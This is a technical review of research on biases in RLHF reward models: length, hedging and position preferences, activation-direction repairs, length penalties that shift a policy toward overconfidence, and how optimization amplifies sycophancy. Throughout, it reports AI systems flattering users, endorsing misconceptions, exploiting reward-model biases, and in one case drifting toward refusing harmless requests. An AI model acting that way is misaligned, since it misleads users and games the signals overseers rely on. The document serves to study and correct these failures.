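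The same trade-off appears when developers correct the scores after training. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating how much of each reward is due to length and subtracting it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied this method to an open reward model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the plainer answer was better, but fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where the more elaborate answer was better, and stayed at 71% overall.

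Shinoda and colleagues' own method replaces the activations of fewer than 2% of the network's neurons with typical values. It largely avoided this trade-off but brought little improvement on the pairs in which the plainer answer was better.

### Newer models that penalize padding

Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models had overcorrected for the preference for long answers. They used grade-school maths problems, because a correct solution stays correct at any length. A language model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would choose the correct solution equally often with or without the padding.

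| Reward model | Correct solution chosen when concise | Correct solution chosen when padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |

Padding counted against the correct solution with every model except the oldest. The AllenAI model scored a short wrong solution higher than a padded correct one 44% of the time.

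Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that they trained the three Skywork models on 26 million comparisons, selected with help from human annotators and language models, and that the models resist stylistic biases. The explanation is plausible, but Fein and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without this curation. The padding may also have been clumsy enough to deserve some penalty.

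The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. Their scores had almost no correlation with length when Fein and colleagues sampled 64 ordinary solutions to each maths problem, and they rose with length across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. The penalty in the maths test may therefore apply mainly to answers padded far beyond their usual length.

### Preference for confident answers

All five reward models also favoured confident wording. Fein and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. They argue that a capable reward model should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

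The models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Skywork-Llama favoured the hedged version only 2.4% of the time. The one exception was the AllenAI model, which favoured the hedged version 63% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions.

The models were also worse at identifying the correct answer when it was hedged and the wrong one was not. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

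### Removing a direction from the network

Fein and colleagues' repair changes a finished reward model without retraining it. It alters the activations, the numbers that make up the network's internal state, just before the final layer turns them into the reward:

1. Run the reward model on pairs of padded and concise correct solutions to the same problems, and record the activations at the last token of each.
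2. Average the activations for the padded solutions, average those for the concise ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference points in the direction that separates long answers from short ones. Scale it to length one and call it p.
3. For every new answer with activations h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part:

h − (p · h) × p

4. Compute the reward from what remains.

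Suppose the final layer takes a weighted sum, with a weight of −0.5 along p. A padded answer that extends 6 units along p loses 3 points, while a concise answer that extends 2 units loses 1. Removing p eliminates this 2-point difference. If the weight were +0.5, the padded answer would have a 2-point advantage, and the same step would eliminate that too. So one method can correct both a preference for length and a penalty against it.

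On the maths test, the repair cut the gap between padded and concise solutions from 34 percentage points to 1 for the oldest model, and from 25 to 6 for the AllenAI model. For the two Skywork-Qwen models, the gap fell from 12 and 14 points to about 3. Skywork-Llama's gap fell only from 7.5 to 5.5, which was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

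Without its preference for length, the oldest model scored slightly below chance on both versions.

Fein and colleagues also tried the repair in best-of-64 sampling on new maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came entirely from the oldest model. The newer models had shown almost no preference for length among ordinary solutions, so there was little to correct.

Removing a direction for hedging worked better. The average penalty on hedged correct answers almost disappeared in four models and became a small bonus of 3.6 points in the oldest. The removal also revealed useful information that the preference for confidence had hidden. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama favoured the unhedged version of a correct MMLU answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. Afterwards, it favoured the unhedged version 65% of the time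 when it could identify the answer as correct and 34% of the time when it could not.

The method also reduced a preference for answer options in certain positions, such as first or last in a list, though less consistently.

### Biases that resisted the repair

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases, because removing one or a few directions corrects much of the bias. They found the bias towards agreeing with the user much harder to remove. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward models could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

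Removing a direction for agreement reduced useful agreement as well as harmful agreement. On one benchmark, the AllenAI model agreed with mistaken users 52% of the time, down only slightly from 55%. When the model was wrong and the user was right, it agreed with the user 20% of the time, down from 78%.

A further test, in which the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations, suggests why. In four of the five models, the classifier distinguished long answers from short ones almost perfectly. It was much worse at distinguishing agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, and for one model it did no better than chance. If a reward model represents both kinds of agreement in nearly the same way, removing one also removes the other.

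The other bias they class as resistant is a preference for the style of particular language models. To measure it, they calculated how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, although two were built on Llama and one on DeBERTa.

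The evidence that style bias is hard to correct is weaker. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content to correct simply, but they report no attempt to remove it from the rewards. In their classifier test, removing one direction left style almost undetectable in four of the five models.

### Deciding how much to correct

Developers can strengthen or weaken a known preference, but too large a change can make the reward model worse. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how strongly a reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its having the right answer. For the larger Skywork-Qwen model, subtracting the standard amount of the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times that amount reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama,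 the standard amount cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half that amount left it unchanged.

How well a correction appears to work also depends on how the correlation is measured. Huang and colleagues' correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues' repair lowered it to 0.04, but only after they built a new direction from general requests instead of reusing the one from maths problems. Even then, in a comparison adjusted for length, the answers the AllenAI model selected after the repair lost more often than they won against those it had selected before.

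Correcting the reward also differs from penalizing length during policy training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how suppressing one bias can shift optimization pressure to another.

The researchers had a clear target for maths, because padding should not change whether a solution is correct. Most requests have no such standard, and the comparisons don't show whether raters chose a longer explanation for its extra detail or simply for its length.

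## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A developer who wants shorter answers can penalize the policy for every token it writes, without changing the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty. The model's answers became shorter, but it got more factual questions wrong and stated slightly higher confidence in its answers.

### The experiment

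The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. The reward came from Skywork-Llama, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalize hedging. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt (four in this case) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers subtracted a charge for length from each score:

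training reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, and trained four policies at each setting from different random seeds. At λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowered the reward by 4 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 4 points means that about 98% of raters prefer one answer to the other, so the extra text had to improve the answer greatly to offset the penalty.

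The researchers then tested all 12 policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave an answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
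| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy and both confidence measures were statistically significant. At λ = 4, accuracy and confidence moved in the same directions, but the changes were too small to be statistically significant with four runs.

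The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 4 points. Lowering every stated probability by a fixed rule would not fully solve the problem, because the policy had also become worse at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

The size of the fall is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 extends from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 3 points either way, so the four runs must have differed considerably.

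### How a penalty on length could raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to correlations among the surface features that a reward model favours. For instance, language models often write more when they are unsure, because qualifications add words.

Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, and a length penalty lowers the score of responses that include those qualifications. Dropping "I'm not entirely sure, but" reduces the length penalty and also raises the score from a reward model that penalizes hedging. Both effects reward the policy for sounding certain. The researchers call such a shift from one bias to another "reward bias substitution".

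The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers did not check whether the reward model scored these policies' confident answers higher than their less confident ones. They also did not measure whether the penalized policies refused more questions, though they think this is unlikely. Stating a probability after a trivia answer also differs from using confident wording in ordinary prose. Finally, the experiment does not show that higher confidence caused the lower accuracy, since the penalty could have caused each separately.

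### An example with two features

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how removing one preference can strengthen the effect of another.

Suppose answers differ only in length (long or short) and tone (hedged or confident). The reward model adds 1 point if an answer is long and 1 point if it is confident. The starting policy's long answers are usually hedged, and its short ones are usually confident. With β = 1, the optimal policy's share of each kind of answer is the starting share times exp(reward), rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

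| Answer | Starting policy | Trained with the length bonus | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 36% | 58% |

Removing the length bonus cuts the share of long answers from 61% to 36%, as intended. It also raises the share of confident answers from 61% to 73%, even though the confidence bonus has not changed. Long answers were mostly hedged, so the two bonuses had been partly cancelling each other.

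Subtracting a point for length, instead of just removing the bonus, would raise the share of confident answers further, to 83%. The real experiment also penalized length, and the penalty was large at λ = 8.

If hedged answers are right 70% of the time and confident ones 50%, removing the length bonus lowers accuracy from 58% to 55%.

### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by two measurements on the trained policy. The first is the change in true reward, meaning the quality the developer actually wants, such as factual accuracy. The second is whether any unwanted feature changed, other than the one the correction targeted.

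| True reward | No other unwanted feature moved | Another unwanted feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other feature. The label means only that confidence rose and accuracy fell, not that one caused the other.

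Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. It can also happen because the correction removes something useful, such as the detail that longer answers often contain, in which case no strength improves on the original reward. Developers can tell these cases apart by applying the correction at several partial strengths and measuring the true reward each time.

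The side effects of a length correction may also depend on whether it was estimated from human choices or from a language model's choices, because the two estimates can differ.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the difference

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy's own answers can combine features in different ways.

In the invented example, the effect of removing the length bonus depends on the starting policy. In the middle row below, all four kinds of answer are equally common at first. In the last row, 40% of answers start out long and confident and 40% short and hedged, which reverses the original pattern.

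| Starting policy | Confident answers, with and without the length bonus | Accuracy, with and without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers mostly hedged | 61% → 73% | 58% → 55% |
| Length and confidence unrelated | 73% → 73% | 55% → 55% |
| Long answers mostly confident | 83% → 73% | 53% → 55% |

The same correction to the same reward model lowers accuracy in one case, leaves it unchanged in another, and raises it in the third. A fixed test set would give the same results in all three cases, because the reward model and the test answers are the same.

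Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their result covers any score computed from a fixed set of answers, using the answers' rewards before and after the correction, their surface features and even their true rewards. They constructed four starting policies for which every such score is identical, but the same correction has a different outcome for each: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Adding items or features to the test set does not help, because the missing information is about the policy. The result applies to the accuracy scores reported by benchmarks such as RewardBench 2.

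The theorem has an exception when the test answers are a sample from the starting policy and β is known. Developers can then weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives, since the sample will contain few of them.

Benchmarks may still be useful in practice despite the theorem. The paper cites an experiment with ten reward models of varying quality, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

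A correction can also change the scale of the rewards without changing ranking accuracy. If it halves every gap between rewards, the answers keep the same order, but the policy trains as if β had doubled and so stays closer to its starting point. A change in behaviour after a correction may therefore come from weaker optimization rather than from removing the bias.

### Testing what the trained policy writes

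The paper's positive result is that developers can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy with the correction and one without, and comparing their answers. They need to measure the true reward and every unwanted feature they care about. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since these measurements define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

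Substitution therefore goes undetected partly because of how developers evaluate their corrections, which they can change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short reinforcement learning run or best-of-n sampling, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.

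Even a careful test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. In the penalty experiment, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen that the penalty made answers 17% shorter with no loss of accuracy, and would have missed the damage that showed up on TriviaQA. Tasks such as giving advice have no answer key, so developers would have to rely on people or on a judge that does not share the reward model's biases.

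The length correction by Huang and colleagues worked across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt, so the two kinds of test can disagree. Lamparth and colleagues used each of five corrected reward models to choose among 64 answers to a prompt, and found that the remaining length preference varied with the task. On general requests, all four newer models favoured shorter answers, although three of them had favoured longer ones before the correction. On maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers.

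The effects on quality also varied. On maths problems, the share of the AllenAI model's chosen answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. On general requests, answers chosen after the correction lost slightly more often than they won for two reward models, and won slightly more often for two others. The correction had looked successful overall on the fixed test, but the results didn't show which reward models it would harm.

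### What 30 published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in reward models or in related training methods. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success:

- Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. For two of them, the evidence came from the researchers' own retests. One of those two was the repair by Fein and colleagues, which lowered quality with the AllenAI model but improved it with the other four.
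- Twelve reported that the corrected policy performed better, but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) is typical of the middle group. It estimates a curved relationship between length and reward and removes it from the scores. The resulting policies wrote less and won more often in comparisons adjusted for length. These results are good evidence that the method reduces verbosity without an obvious loss of quality, but they don't show how it affected other features. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although hedging is likely to be one of the first things a length penalty discourages.

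Correcting several biases together should leave the policy fewer biases to exploit. Li and colleagues targeted length, sycophancy and format, and Shinoda and colleagues, whose work the survey does not cover, also designed their method for several biases. But such a correction can still affect the policy differently than it affects results on the test set. The survey leaves the method of Li and colleagues unclassified because their results do not distinguish removing bias from improving performance generally.

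Many of these corrections may work as intended, and a lack of evidence for clean success is not evidence of substitution. The direct evidence of substitution during RLHF comes from one experiment with a small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Larger policies might keep their factual accuracy under the same penalty, and a milder penalty might do little harm.

The paper also describes a similar result from another group, which tested a length penalty on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's preference for the penalized policy's answers still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. The group did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

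In a separate case, researchers gave some comparisons more weight than others to make a reward model less dependent on style. Its accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to the reduced weight on comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The reward model may have come to favour refusing harmless requests, or it may have lost useful information about length. The reported results do not show which.

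### Shorter answers and agreement with the user

A length penalty might also affect whether a model agrees with the user, because explaining why someone is wrong can take more words than endorsing what they did. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this connection in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault.

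A language model had labelled each answer by whether it endorsed the post author's behaviour. Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for which model answered and which post it answered. The models' separate verdicts on whether the author was at fault had no reliable connection with the length of the original answers. The two measures of agreement matched for only 72% of answers, so the result depends on how researchers define sycophancy.

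These data show a correlation in finished models but do not test the effect of penalizing length during training. In the penalty experiment, the researchers tested this by challenging the policies' answers and counting how often a policy abandoned a correct one. The rate was 58% without the penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, with no statistically significant change. The model had already abandoned 65% of its correct answers before training, which the researchers suggest left little room for the penalty to make it worse.

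## How agreement with the user is learned from raters and amplified by training

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or good judgement requires a different response. People often like hearing that they are right, so a reward model that favours agreement may be predicting their choices correctly, a problem that mostly does not arise when a reward model favours length.

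An early study from Anthropic, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined what such feedback rewards.

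### What raters chose

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression trained to predict the rater's choice from these labels was right on 71.3% of new comparisons, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

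Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points with everything else equal. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

This analysis does not separate agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did so for three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

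| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena's voters leaned the other way, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted an invalid moral claim. The bias therefore depends on who is choosing, what they are judging and what instructions they are given.

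If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn from justified agreement that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models on the three datasets to test it.

Preferences about answers to personal advice requests are similarly mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 such requests from three other datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

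### Convincing answers to mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreeing with the user means endorsing something false. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

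The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, because the bare corrections contained none. The model usually scored corrections that included an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers then chose between the sycophantic answers and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Some of their errors probably came from failing to spot a false argument rather than from enjoying flattery. Access to sources might fix those errors, but it would do little about a preference for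 flattery.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on agreement with the user. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes and to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion of a text.

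The researchers compared this reward model with the same model given an extra exchange at the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling with the added exchange consistently gave less sycophantic results. The same network could therefore favour truth more strongly than it did by default.

In a harder test, a policy instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have selected one about 25% of the time.

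### How a small preference becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes agreement more common. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the claim and 0 for one that does not. Because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) / Z,

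change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(reward/β)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the starting policy. Since Z is always positive, training increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than the others.

When optimization is weak (β is large), exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

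The last step connects this gap to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers equals the log-odds of choosing the first:

reward gap = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Averaging these log-odds over all pairs gives the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. If the average is positive, raters are biased towards agreement by this measure, and weak optimization will amplify the bias.

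Suppose raters choose agreement 62% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also that every agreeing answer gets the same bonus of 0.5, with rewards otherwise distributed alike in the two groups. Optimization then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/β). For a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, the results are:

| KL coefficient (β) | Odds of agreeing multiply by | Agreement after training |
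|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

At β = 0.1, a correction that 38% of raters preferred appears only 3% of the time. The reward model in this example reproduces the raters' choices exactly, but optimization makes the response favored by a moderate majority appear almost every time.

How often a policy agrees after training also depends on how often it agreed before. At β = 0.1, a policy that began by agreeing 0.1% of the time would end at about 13%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has less agreement to amplify when the policy is confident in its own knowledge.

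Best-of-n sampling works in much the same way, but it weights answers by their rank instead of their exponentiated reward. If answers that agree with the user are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones, a larger n selects them more often.

### When the simple calculation fails

The example depends on the constant bonus. Real rewards vary within each group, and strong optimization gives most weight to the highest ones.

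Suppose instead that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1%, which are excellent, score 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average score. At β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 36%, as the averages would lead us to expect. At β = 0.2, it falls to about 0.1%, because nearly all the probability moves to the few excellent corrections. Similarly, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers could outweigh a general preference for corrections.

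Raters can also choose agreement in most comparisons without giving it a higher average reward. If nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, at about −0.09.

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and a policy that reaches the optimum. They also assume that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds when choices follow this pattern only roughly, if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error in fitting their choices.

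These complications help explain the mixed results for Claude 2. Whether optimization increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the starting policy and the strength of the optimization, and the best-of-n and reinforcement learning tests differed in both.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three open reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions in which the user also stated a mistaken belief or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model was told to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate.

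The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This rate was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones had no clear advantage. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these models were not simply rewarding agreement.

The researchers then tested best-of-n on answers from a separate policy. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic where the measured gap favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. A version of that policy already trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO.

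This supports the predicted direction of change, but the gap is hard to interpret. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts also contain no real misconception. In one, the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

Reward models are not the only source of agreement. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that earlier training contributed. Sycophancy is hard to measure in models that have only been pretrained, because they often don't give usable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested every released version of the models from three training pipelines and found that only 15% to 48% of the pretrained models' answers were both coherent and responsive. *Locating Sycophancy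 Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting results from two studies, one that found sycophancy in pretrained models and another that failed to reproduce the finding on OpenAI's pretrained models.

Giving a model information about the user can also increase inappropriate agreement without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

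### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

They looked for the policy that stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF result without agreeing more often than the starting policy did. There is exactly one, and the penalty that produces it is

λ = β × log(average exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers / average exp(reward/β) for correcting answers)

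If the formula gives a negative number, training would not have increased agreement, so λ is set to zero. In the example with the constant bonus, the ratio at β = 0.1 is 148, so λ is 0.1 × log 148, or 0.5. The penalty exactly cancels the bonus, and agreement stays at 20%. The penalty is meant to keep training from amplifying sycophancy, not to remove sycophancy that was already there.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, so they also describe a single penalty that applies to all prompts with false claims and holds agreement steady on average. They did not train a policy with either version.

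In a similar earlier experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from the activations of an open reward model. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. Some prompts mentioned that the user liked the poem and others that the user disliked it.

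Sampling more comments made the chosen one depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, and less with the corrected reward. But a poem has no correct verdict, so the test could not show whether the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. That is a real risk, because Fein and colleagues found it hard to remove one kind of agreement without the other.

The correction by Shapira and colleagues avoids this problem in principle because it applies only where the user's claim is false. In practice, a developer needs a system that can recognize a false claim, even one that is only implied, and judge whether an answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues note that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

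The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched human judgements on about 92% of examples, but they did not use it as a training penalty. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two well-known sycophancy tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One of these tests was ELEPHANT. *FIGS* (2026) found that ELEPHANT's measure of validation flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. A policy trained to avoid that flag might become colder without becoming more honest.

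A bias toward agreement is much easier to remove from a reward model when the agreement is a stock phrase. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers in a set of comparisons, usually the preferred ones. In the most heavily altered version of the set, an ordinary reward model identified the better answer 79.7% of the time when the phrase appeared in the worse one. Their method for removing known biases raised this to 86.2%. They knew exactly which answers contained the phrase, and it had nothing to do with the content, whereas real agreement is often part of the content.

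Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human judgement with explicit rules or oversight by models. That helps only if the rules or models don't also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for "social harmony", and these rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values likely to have this effect, they trained one small policy on criteria that emphasized the value and another on criteria that suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement was higher in the policy trained on the emphasizing criteria for all 20 values, by about 3 percentage points on average.

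### How people respond to flattering advice

The strongest evidence that people reward sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average.

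The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

| Change with the sycophantic reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
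| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Whether the advice was warm or neutral in tone made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that it came from an AI.

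Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Some described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

All the participants lived in the United States. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval but included no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Participants also rated a single adviser instead of choosing between two answers, so their ratings don't translate directly into a Bradley–Terry gap.

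Still, a reward model trained to predict these ratings would be accurate in scoring the sycophantic advice higher. The fault may lie in the raters' choices, because what people approve of right after reading an answer differs from what helps them repair a friendship. The preference for padding is a different problem, since a reward model can favour long answers far more strongly than its raters did.

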